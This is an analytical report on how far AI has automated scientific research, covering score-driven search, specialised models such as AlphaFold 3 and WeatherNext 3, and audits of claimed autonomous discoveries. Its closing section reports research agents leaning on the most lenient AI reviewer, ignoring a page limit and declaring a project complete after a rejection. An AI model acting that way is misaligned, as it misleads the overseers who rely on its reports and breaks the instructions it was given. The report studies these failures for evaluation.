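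A simulator can sometimes replace the experiment. Google scored scheduling rules on a simulation of its data centres and then confirmed the gain on the real machines. That worked because Google had detailed records of its machines and jobs, but nobody has a comparably accurate simulation of a patient.

### How much of research comes after the score

The Gemini kernel is the strongest evidence that at least one part of AI research could be automated before AI reached general competence. Specialists had spent months at a time on that work, and a 2025 model did it in days, although it would have failed at most office jobs. The model didn't need to remember earlier work or notice that a plan had gone wrong, because the store of programs kept its previous attempts and the score showed its mistakes.

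The main objection is that the loop automates only the research that comes after someone has chosen a score. How much research this leaves out depends on the field. In matrix multiplication, mathematicians had agreed on what to count since at least 1969 and had spent decades searching for a lower number, so AlphaEvolve took over much of their work. For single-cell data, a large part of the scientific work was deciding what the software should preserve and how to measure it, and other researchers had finished that before ERA started.

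Even in mathematics, stating the problem well can be the hard part. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems in AlphaEvolve's first tests and advised on how to present them. In the kissing problem, counting the balls that fit doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless arrangement, so researchers score the total overlap instead. The few hours that Georgiev and colleagues needed for a typical setup may understate the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

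Machines have started to do some of this too. An agent on EinsteinArena replaced the leaderboard's score for the kissing problem with a smoother one of its own because the original was awkward to optimise. It then found that the numbers in its near-solution were close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact arrangement of 594 balls. In September 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported new records in 19 dimensions from a system of agents that also devised new mathematical descriptions of the problem. This weakens the objection, since these agents did more than edit programs inside a fixed formulation. But people still chose kissing numbers as the problem, and each advance counted because it raised a number that people had chosen.

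The objection therefore rules out the claim that these systems automate research as a whole, but not the claim that they automate a valuable stage of it. This supports the view that AI will automate research before it reaches general competence, but only slightly, because searching against an automatic score is not limited to science. According to Mitchell, AlphaEvolve's early users also tried it in logistics and financial services. A delivery company with a good measure of its costs can use the same loop as a mathematician. The method also doesn't work for all of science, since a biologist without a cheap test can't use it.

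## Dividing credit between specialised scientific models and general language models

Some of AI's best-known scientific gains came from specialised scientific models rather than language models. Each specialised model does one job, such as predicting the shape of a protein or next week's weather. If such models could do most scientific work, that would support the science-first view. Scientific gains from general models support it less, because those models also do office work.

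### AlphaFold 3

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in one of those shapes. Working out a structure in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the structures of proteins. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the approach to proteins combined with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. A prediction goes like this:

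1. The user enters the sequence of each protein, DNA or RNA chain, and a line of text that describes each small molecule.
2. Software looks up related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in a protein tend to change together across species, they are often close together in the folded shape.
3. A neural network builds a table with an entry for every pair of units, such as two amino acids, and refines it in 48 stages.
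4. A second network starts with the atoms in random positions and, guided by the table, removes the randomness little by little until every atom has a place.
5. The model estimates how far off each part of the structure is likely to be.

The fourth step is diffusion. The developers trained the network to recover the true positions of atoms in known structures from randomly shifted ones. These structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of decades of laboratory results. Diffusion models tend to produce neat shapes for parts of a protein that are actually floppy, so the developers also trained the network on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which represents such parts as loose loops.

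One test compared AlphaFold 3 with Vina, a standard program for fitting drugs to proteins, on 428 structures of a protein with a small molecule attached. A prediction counted as correct if the root mean square distance between the small molecule's predicted and true atom positions was less than 2 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) A prediction could pass even if one atom was further off than that. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 ångströms give √((1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4), or about 1.7. AlphaFold 3 did much better than Vina, even though Vina had information from the solved structure that a chemist with a new problem would lack. Google put the gain over the best traditional methods at about 50%.

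AlphaFold 3 also beat programs designed only for proteins bound to DNA or RNA. On ten RNA structures from a prediction contest, it did better than the best automatic entry but worse than one produced with help from human experts. Covering more kinds of molecule may therefore help even a specialised model, although AlphaFold 3 also had a newer design than its rivals, which could explain its better results.

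AlphaFold 3 still predicts static structures. The protein cereblon, for example, is open when empty and closes around certain drugs, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases, so a biologist has to know enough to doubt the prediction.

### WeatherNext 3

Google DeepMind's GenCast learned to forecast the weather from past weather, whereas traditional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of a moving atmosphere. According to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), GenCast takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and uses diffusion to generate the state 12 hours later. It then uses that state to generate the next, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps. Repeating the forecast with new random noise gives another possible future, and the spread of these futures shows how uncertain the forecast is. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez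 and Alet, 2023) reported that the model beat the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

The current successor, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), works in six-hour steps and fills in many variables hour by hour. It starts from two recent estimates of the atmosphere and the latest hourly satellite images, and produces 64 possible futures. Its training data include weather records back to 1959 and readings from ships, buoys and thousands of weather stations. To test it fairly, the researchers trained one version on data up to the end of 2023 and scored it on 2024.

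The score penalises overconfidence, as ERA's did for hospital admissions. WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2 by about 5% for upper-atmosphere conditions, which gives roughly six more hours of warning at the same accuracy. Forecasting used to gain about a day per decade, so six hours is about two and a half years of progress at that pace. At weather stations left out of training, WeatherNext 3's short-range temperature forecasts were up to 40% better than those of the European physics-based system.

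Hurricane forecasters already rely on this family of models. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reported that its model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) reported that in October conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle. One storm could be luck, but Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found in September that the model's track forecasts had been more accurate that year than the US National Hurricane Center's own. A storm's strength is harder to predict, and Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, note that AI weather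 models persistently underestimate it.

Nobody fully understands why the cyclone model is so accurate. It works on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, though specialists had thought that forecasting a storm's strength needed much finer detail. Google DeepMind calls the reason for the model's accuracy an open research question, which people will have to answer.

### Genomes and crystals

AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given type of cell. To study a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the normal and the altered sequence and compares the predictions. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained to predict the next letter of DNA, using about 9 trillion letters from across the tree of life. A mutation that makes a sequence much less probable under the model is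 more likely to be harmful. Chatbots get their breadth from the same training task, so Evo 2 is a specialist mainly because of its data.

Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, proposes crystals, partly by swapping elements in known ones, and predicts which would be stable. It produced 2.2 million structures, about 380,000 of which made the final list of stable materials. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Critics objected that replacing an element with a close relative adds an entry but may teach chemists nothing. Some entries may also be ordered versions of known crystals whose atoms are actually mixed at random. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which shows that many of its predictions were sound, but these laboratories had not needed GNoME to find the materials.

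| Model | Input | Output | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Sequences and small molecules | Positions of atoms | Deciding which molecules matter and how they move |
| WeatherNext 3 | Recent weather and satellite images | 64 possible futures | Explaining the weather and deciding whom to warn |
| AlphaGenome | Up to a million letters of DNA | Predicted laboratory measurements | Deciding which mutations to study and whether they cause disease |
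| Evo 2 | DNA | Probabilities and new sequences | Deciding what a sequence is for and testing it |
| GNoME | Known crystals | Candidates and their predicted stability | Deciding what is new, useful and possible to make |

Each of these specialised models does one step of research extremely well, but none can work on a problem in another field or even read a paper about its own.

### A general model on physics calculations

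The strongest evidence on the other side comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. In one problem, the agent has to find the typical width of the disturbances that first develop at a certain height in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. This requires it to set up a three-dimensional simulation, solve the Navier–Stokes equations numerically and measure the result.

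The agents were ordinary commercial products, not specialised for physics. They could search the web and run code but got no hints. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

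No single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems, so the breadth is as striking as the accuracy. But Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. Experts often wrote a problem by changing the conditions in a calculation they had recently published. Some also used AI while solving their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked to AI companies.

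A calculation with a definite answer also comes late in a physicist's work, after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something calculable. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions. They also wrote in October that agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A month later, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems about black holes.

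### Both kinds of model on the same biology

Direct comparisons in biology give mixed results. Most compare a general language model with one given extra training in science, and those two differ less than GPT-6 Astra and AlphaFold do.

On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning from images of experimental evidence, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The specialised models may have been smaller or less well trained, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

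*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) comes closer to separating them. Its developers trained a very large model with broad scientific and general abilities on essentially the same biological data as an older specialist model, Biology-Instruction, though they rewrote the data in more fluent prose. The larger, more capable model got much better results from that data. It scored 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on predicting how brightly a protein glows, and 72.70 to 19.79 on predicting which reaction an enzyme speeds up. The developers were testing their own model, but these gaps are too large to be explained by a favourable choice of settings.

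General ability is not enough by itself. *MemSFT* (2026) found that Qwen3 models, which do well on general tests, did poorly on a set of biology tasks until they had specialised training. *BioTool* (2026) tested how well models turn requests into correct queries to a biological database. A small model with 4 billion parameters, trained on examples of such queries, scored 15% higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best commercial model in the test. Claude 4.5 Sonnet dates from 2025, and a late-2026 model might close the gap, but specialised training can help more than general ability when a task depends on knowing a database's exact codes and settings.

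*The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) ranked 13 general and specialised models on tasks involving biological molecules and found that none was best at every task. A small general model from Nvidia came first overall.

Specialised training can also make a model worse at tasks unlike those it trained on. According to *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), repeated training on the same protein data kept raising scores on similar proteins, while scores on unfamiliar ones peaked early and then fell. *MemSFT* found that ordinary specialised training badly damaged a model's ability to do mathematics and follow instructions. Putting the new knowledge in a separate memory module avoided most of the damage. Researchers need to handle unfamiliar cases, so these results are evidence against the idea that more training in its own field could turn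 a narrow language model into a scientist.

### Agents that use specialised models as tools

Developers increasingly combine the two kinds of model by having a general agent call specialised models as tools. Suppose a laboratory wants a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. An agent reads the literature, proposes 200 candidates and sends each to AlphaFold 3 along with the enzyme's sequence. It drops the candidates with poor confidence scores and writes a report on the rest. The language model plans the work, and AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures far more accurately than the language model could by itself.

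*Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that link reading, hypotheses, tools and experiments in this way, and expects people to remain central to framing the problems. The arrangement resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that one general model now manages the services. It has also reached consumers. Google announced in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) that the forecasts were available in its chatbot Gemini, so a person who asks about tomorrow's rain may not know which kind of model produced the forecast.

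One way to assign credit in such a system is to remove a component and measure what is lost. Suppose the laboratory tests 100 molecules from each of four setups:

| Setup | Molecules that work |
|---|---|
| Agent with AlphaFold 3 | 20 |
| Agent with an older docking program | 8 |
| Fixed script with AlphaFold 3 | 12 |
| Fixed script with the older program | 5 |

Replacing AlphaFold 3 loses 12 successes and replacing the agent loses 8. These losses add up to 20, but the full system gained only 15 over the simplest one. The agent and AlphaFold 3 make each other more useful, so the losses show how much the system depends on each part but can't be used to divide the credit. Each loss also depends on what replaces the part. If a skilled chemist replaced the agent and the system still found 20 successes, the agent would seem to have added nothing, even though it had done a chemist's work.

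*TheoPhysEval* allows a rough version of this test. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with web search and 46 without it, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a weaker general model, solved only 27 with web search in the same scaffold as GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a single run, so the difference of three problems could be chance, but the difference of 22 is not. Most of the credit belongs to the general model, which had evidently learned much of the physics literature in training. All the agents could still write and run programs, so the results don't show how much numerical software contributed.

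Weather forecasting is the opposite case, because WeatherNext 3 contains no language model. It does depend on older science, since its starting estimates of the atmosphere and most of its training data come from the kind of physics-based model that it outperforms. AlphaFold 3 similarly depends on structures that experimenters spent decades collecting.

The test should also cover how a tool was made. People designed AlphaFold 3 and WeatherNext 3, but ERA's language model wrote the single-cell software that beat the published methods, even though that software runs without a language model. As agents write more scientific software, more gains that look specialised will come from general models.

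### What the credit implies for the order

Specialised models can speed up science without general competence. One system, for example, gave forecasters an extra day of warning even though it could not write text. This supports Karnofsky's point that something narrower than AGI can have large effects. But it is weak evidence that AI will automate research before it reaches general competence, because automating research requires AI to do a researcher's whole job. A better AlphaFold would predict more structures more accurately, but someone would still have to decide which ones were worth predicting.

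Gains from general models link research automation to general competence, because an improvement that helps with physics may also help with a budget or a contract. The link is loose, though, because a model can evidently calculate well without having good judgement. GPT-6 Astra made one mistake in 50 physics problems, but it was also among the models whose research papers all failed the scientists' conditions in Lee and colleagues' study.

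If AI learns to choose questions and interpret results, general models will most likely be the ones that do so, since specialised models are not being built to do either. That moderately favours research automation arriving close to general competence rather than long before it. Specialised models would then speed up the automated researcher.

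## Finding the machine's share in discoveries called autonomous

AI companies have begun to describe some results as discoveries their systems made on their own. A checked proof at least settles whether a mathematical result is right, but a company can announce a discovery in biology before anyone understands it, and people may have done much of the work. Such an announcement is evidence of automated research only to the extent that the AI did the work.

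### Six questions to ask

1. Who chose the question?
2. Who proposed the hypothesis?
3. Who designed and ran the experiment?
4. Who picked this result, and from how many attempts?
5. Who checked that it was new?
6. Has anyone else reproduced it?

Announcements often leave out how many attempts the system made, and that number can change what a result means. Suppose a system tests 100 false hypotheses and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. About five will look true, and a company that publishes only those five will make its system look highly capable.

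Some philosophers hold that only something with real understanding can make a discovery, which would exclude today's AI whatever it found. Duede and Friedman argue against this view in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. The six questions apply either way, because they concern who did each piece of work, not who counts as the discoverer.

### The claim about 950 agents

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) presented the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The post credits Claude with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists adapted it into a tool for editing genes. Researchers first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, so a similar pattern elsewhere is worth investigating.

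Anthropic's team told Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. It used 949 separate sessions, described as "950 agents." In each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks.

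While pursuing a side line of inquiry, one agent read the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 letters long.

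People chose the question. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues picked reverse transcriptases as the test case for *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the paper behind the announcement, because biotechnology already relies on these enzymes. The instruction was short, but it directed the agents to a family of enzymes in which biologists had already made useful finds. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who noted that four of the six authors on the reverse transcriptase paper are senior molecular biologists.

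Claude's best claim to credit is its hypothesis that the three parts belong together. Ordinary genome-search software sorts results by features that someone listed in advance, so it misses other oddities. Specialists catch some of these by reading the sequences directly, but they can't read billions. The transcripts that Yoon and colleagues examined show an agent doing this work, and the team also traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

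Agents ran the database search, and human scientists did the laboratory work. The scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that the array has a function. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody has shown that ART can edit genes.

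The agents did most of the selection. They gathered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people, who then studied ART, from one of those reports, in the laboratory. To judge how well the agents select, a biologist would also need to know how many of the other 18 reports were worth reading. A system that finds one interesting pattern in 19 reports is still useful, but it leaves more of the judgement to its readers than a system that finds 15.

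The agent searched the literature to check whether its finding was new, but such a search can't reveal unpublished work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already described the system in 2022, according to *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026). He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. Mestre told CNN that the two findings are essentially the same, according to Recul. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove it played a part, but he suspects the search drew on more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous" implies. Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations.

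Mestre could be right that he was first even if Claude found the pattern independently. In that case, Claude still did the work, and only the claim of novelty is wrong. If his conversations had reached the model's training data, Claude's share would be smaller. The transcripts suggest that the find was independent, because they show the agent noticing the repeats in raw DNA, but they can't show what made the model likely to notice them.

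No outside group has reproduced the laboratory results, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Mestre's unpublished work may be the closest to a confirmation. If its results match, the pattern is more likely to be real, but Anthropic's claim to be first is weaker.

Critics also questioned whether finding a pattern counts as a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises the objections in MIT Technology Review, which noted that the enzyme was already known and only the pattern around it was claimed as new. The biologist Lucas Harrington argued that spotting an odd group of genes and repeats is usually easy, and that a real discovery would explain what the system is for. The magazine called the agents' contribution laboratory grunt work, but accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate science and that it is notable for a general-purpose chatbot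 to do this. It also complained that asking whether Claude itself made a discovery forces a choice between calling the work a breakthrough or a failure.

The history of CRISPR mostly supports Harrington. Researchers first reported its repeats in 1987, but it became a programmable tool for cutting DNA only in 2012, and most of the important work came in between. Still, "grunt work" undersells what the agent did, because it left its planned path when something looked odd. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", according to Recul. It is fair to credit Claude with a promising observation, which it made with little supervision in a search that experts had set up.

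### Four earlier systems

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Google's AI co-scientist, which generates hypotheses for a research goal that a scientist supplies. Some of its agents propose ideas and others criticise them. The system then compares the ideas in pairwise debates, rates them the way chess players are rated, and refines the winners. Its suggestions included existing drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

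Its most striking result came from a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had spent years finding the answer and had not yet published it. In about two days the system produced five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched their finding, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses to get into new hosts. Penadés later told New Scientist that the parts of the answer had already been published separately, and that the system had put them together. Combining them is still impressive, but it is easier than finding an answer whose parts are not yet known.

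Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, went further into the experimental cycle. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave it a disease, the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. It went like this:

1. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris.
2. It suggested drugs and a test in cultured cells.
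3. People ran the test.
4. Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment and suggested more drugs.

The best candidate was ripasudil, an eye drop that doctors already prescribed for glaucoma. FutureHouse reported that nobody had proposed it for this disease before. A drug that helps cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient, and Robin's paper included no trial in people.

Kosmos, Robin's successor, works on data that scientists have already collected. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kosmos* that in one run of up to 12 hours, the system reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code. Scientists who used it estimated that a run equaled six months of their own work. Independent scientists checked statements from its reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. If a conclusion rests on three such statements, and their errors are independent, the chance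 that all three are right is 0.794³, or about 50%.

Kosmos was less accurate at interpreting its findings than the average suggests, and interpretations are also what readers can least easily check by rerunning code. Only about 58% of its interpretive statements were accurate, compared with about 86% of those about data analysis and about 82% of those about the literature.

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, does machine-learning research, where experiments are programs. It proposes ideas, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sakana chose three of the system's papers and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to a conference workshop on negative results. One paper, about a training method that didn't help, received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana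 withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and Sakana judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

In 2026 *Nature* published an article on the AI Scientist. The journal's reviewers were judging a human-written account of the system rather than a discovery it had made, so publication is stronger evidence that the system is interesting than that its science is good.

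### What the cases have in common

In the table below, a case passes one of the first five lines if AI did that work without people. It passes the last line if an outside group obtained the same result.

| Stage | ART | AI co-scientist (bacterial DNA) | Robin (ripasudil) | Kosmos (seven highlighted findings) | AI Scientist (workshop paper) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People chose the disease | People | People set the theme | 0 of 5 |
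| Proposing the hypothesis | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | 5 of 5 |
| Designing and running the experiment | AI searched, people did laboratory work | People | AI designed, people ran | AI analysed people's data | AI | 1 of 5 |
| Picking the result | AI cut the list to 19, people chose | AI ranked it first, people publicised it | AI ranked drugs, people chose which to test | People | People chose three papers | 0 of 5 |
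| Checking that it was new | AI, then people; disputed | Not new | AI, then people | People; three were not new | AI, then people | 0 of 5 |
| Reproduction by others | No | Yes, beforehand | Not reported | Three of seven | Not reported | 1 of 5 |

AI proposed the hypothesis in every case. The only system that also ran its whole experiment worked in machine learning, where it needed no laboratory. The only case that fully passes the reproduction test does so because other scientists had already made the same finding, so it can't also count as new. Kosmos has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its three findings with outside support are the three that repeated existing manuscripts.

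Companies chose these cases to show what their systems could do, so a typical run is probably less impressive. But a strict pass mark hides some progress. Robin chose its own approach to the disease, and the AI Scientist chose its own topic within a theme, which is about as much freedom as many doctoral students get.

### Many ideas, uneven judgement

AI contributes hypotheses most reliably, so their quality matters. In a 2026 study, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They were well placed to judge, because scientists usually know which next steps from their own work are obvious, which have already failed and which would be worth a year's work. But an idea derived from one paper will tend to stay close to it, and a scientist's rating is only a prediction of how the research would turn out.

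The models' ideas were narrow and included no null hypotheses, which are claims that an effect doesn't exist. For example, if several papers report that a protein slows tumour growth, a model might propose testing the protein in another tumour or at another dose, whereas a sceptical biologist might propose that the original effect came from a contaminated cell line. Testing the biologist's idea could save the field years of work, but a system that only extends published findings would never suggest it.

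Automated judges also agreed only weakly with the experts. This is a problem for any system that generates many ideas and relies on a model to sort them, as the AI co-scientist's tournament does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ideas would work and a laboratory can test 20. Choosing at random would find one good idea on average. A weak judge that made each good idea twice as likely to be chosen as a bad one would find about two, while a perfect judge would find 20. Generating another 1,000 ideas of the same quality would hardly help.

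Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that producing hypotheses faster than anyone can verify them could hinder science.

### Weak models, slow laboratories or few attempts

Autonomous discovery in the empirical sciences is still rare. None of the five cases passes more than two lines of the audit, and the two newest results in the table, ART and the Kosmos findings, pass only one each. Theoretical physics may be moving faster, but the open problems Fable 5.2 solved in that field are closer to mathematics than to laboratory work.

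Slow laboratories are an important cause. A September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that AI was speeding up research more than laboratory work (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Of 637 scientists surveyed, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

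Models do better where a test is quick and clear. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed small proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. People chose the targets, many of them already well studied, and a standard measurement showed whether a protein attached to its target. There is no such measurement for finding out what ART does, because somebody first has to guess what to measure.

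But laboratory delays can't explain the AI Scientist's modest paper or Kosmos's poor interpretations, since neither system had to wait for bench experiments. Controlled tests of newer agents on unpublished questions in AI research also found serious weaknesses. In these cases the models' judgement was at fault. Some other failures come from the data that agents have to search. Anthropic points out that biological databases contain many misleading records, such as partial genomes that look complete, and argues that better tools for finding the right records would help even if the models stayed the same.

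The shortage of attempts is harder to assess. The AI co-scientist, Robin, Kosmos and the AI Scientist's workshop paper all date from 2025, when models were much weaker, so they are poor evidence of what a late-2026 model could do in the same role. There were also far more attempts in mathematics. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model fully solved about 6% of them. A biology laboratory with the same success rate that could test only 20 hypotheses a year would expect about one success a year. The shortage is therefore partly due to slow laboratories, and faster experiments could make the same models look much more capable.

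Slow laboratories probably explain most of the shortage of confirmed discoveries in biology, while weak judgement explains more of it in fields where experiments run on computers. Only weak judgement bears much on whether research or general competence comes first, because a model could do all of a researcher's thinking and still have to wait two years for a clinical trial. A model that can't tell which of its own ideas deserve the trial is not doing all of that thinking, and it would have similar trouble deciding which of 20 proposals a business should fund. The evidence from the empirical sciences therefore slightly favours the two milestones arriving close together over research being automated first, though current models have made so few attempts that this could easily change.

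## Testing agents on research questions with no answer key

In the second half of 2026, three groups set agents open-ended research tasks instead of relying on discoveries that companies chose to announce. They had experts judge the results or scored them against criteria that experts had approved.

### Why benchmarks and peer review fall short

Benchmarks are limited in the same way as search against an automatic score, because someone has already decided what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can't use trial and error against a score to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise when to start again.

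Peer reviewers judge such decisions, because they read the whole paper, but they often disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Undisclosed attempts are a problem here too, since an extra AI-written paper costs little to produce. A developer who submits 20 weak papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has an 88% chance of getting at least one in. In 2025 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. This acceptance doesn't show how reliably Zochi produces good research, though it sounds more impressive than the AI Scientist's workshop paper. People also helped prepare the manuscript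 and answer the reviewers.

### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues developed the shadow evaluation to avoid both problems. An agent works on the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find their answer online or remember it from training. The authors have spent months on the question, so they can tell real progress from a plausible imitation.

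The study, published in August 2026, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" of language models. If developers train a model to be more cheerful and then subtract the numbers in the old network from those in the new one, the difference acts as a direction towards cheerfulness. The agent had to find out whether researchers could use such directions to measure, control and combine a model's traits.

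The other paper, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables such as patient records. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new patients differ from earlier ones, and it may take months to learn which predictions were wrong. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed in harmless ways. The alarm also had to use something specific to how these models work internally.

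The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for graphics chips, its own virtual computer and web access. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. They could delegate work to subagents and get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

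People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, asked for clearer writing, and extended the five-day deadline by a day because the agents' drafts had not met the agents' own standard.

### Good engineering and two rejections

The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). Before the experiment, 12 of the study's collaborators guessed the chance of at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%.

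The TabPFN agent tested several internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, so its test results were correct, but a handful of failures didn't justify the general conclusion. The agent then recommended a different alarm that largely repeated published methods.

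David Africa, an author of the personas paper, called the agent's choices of method "bizarre". For example, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not anything else about it has changed. Africa did find it interesting that a model trained only on the style of misaligned answers did not start to give harmful ones.

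The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from the scaffold bug. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and both sets of authors noted that they had started from similar ideas themselves.

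Most of the trouble began when those first ideas failed. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five weaknesses.

| Weakness | Example from the runs |
|---|---|
| Misjudging what makes a publishable paper | Both agents gave weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, although the other reviewers were much more critical |
| Responding uncreatively to criticism | The TabPFN agent revised its paper through ten rounds of "weak reject", mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims |
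| Not abandoning dead ends | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed course in the 100 or more hours that remained |
| Misjudging time and money | The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers ran to a tenth page despite a nine-page limit |

Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

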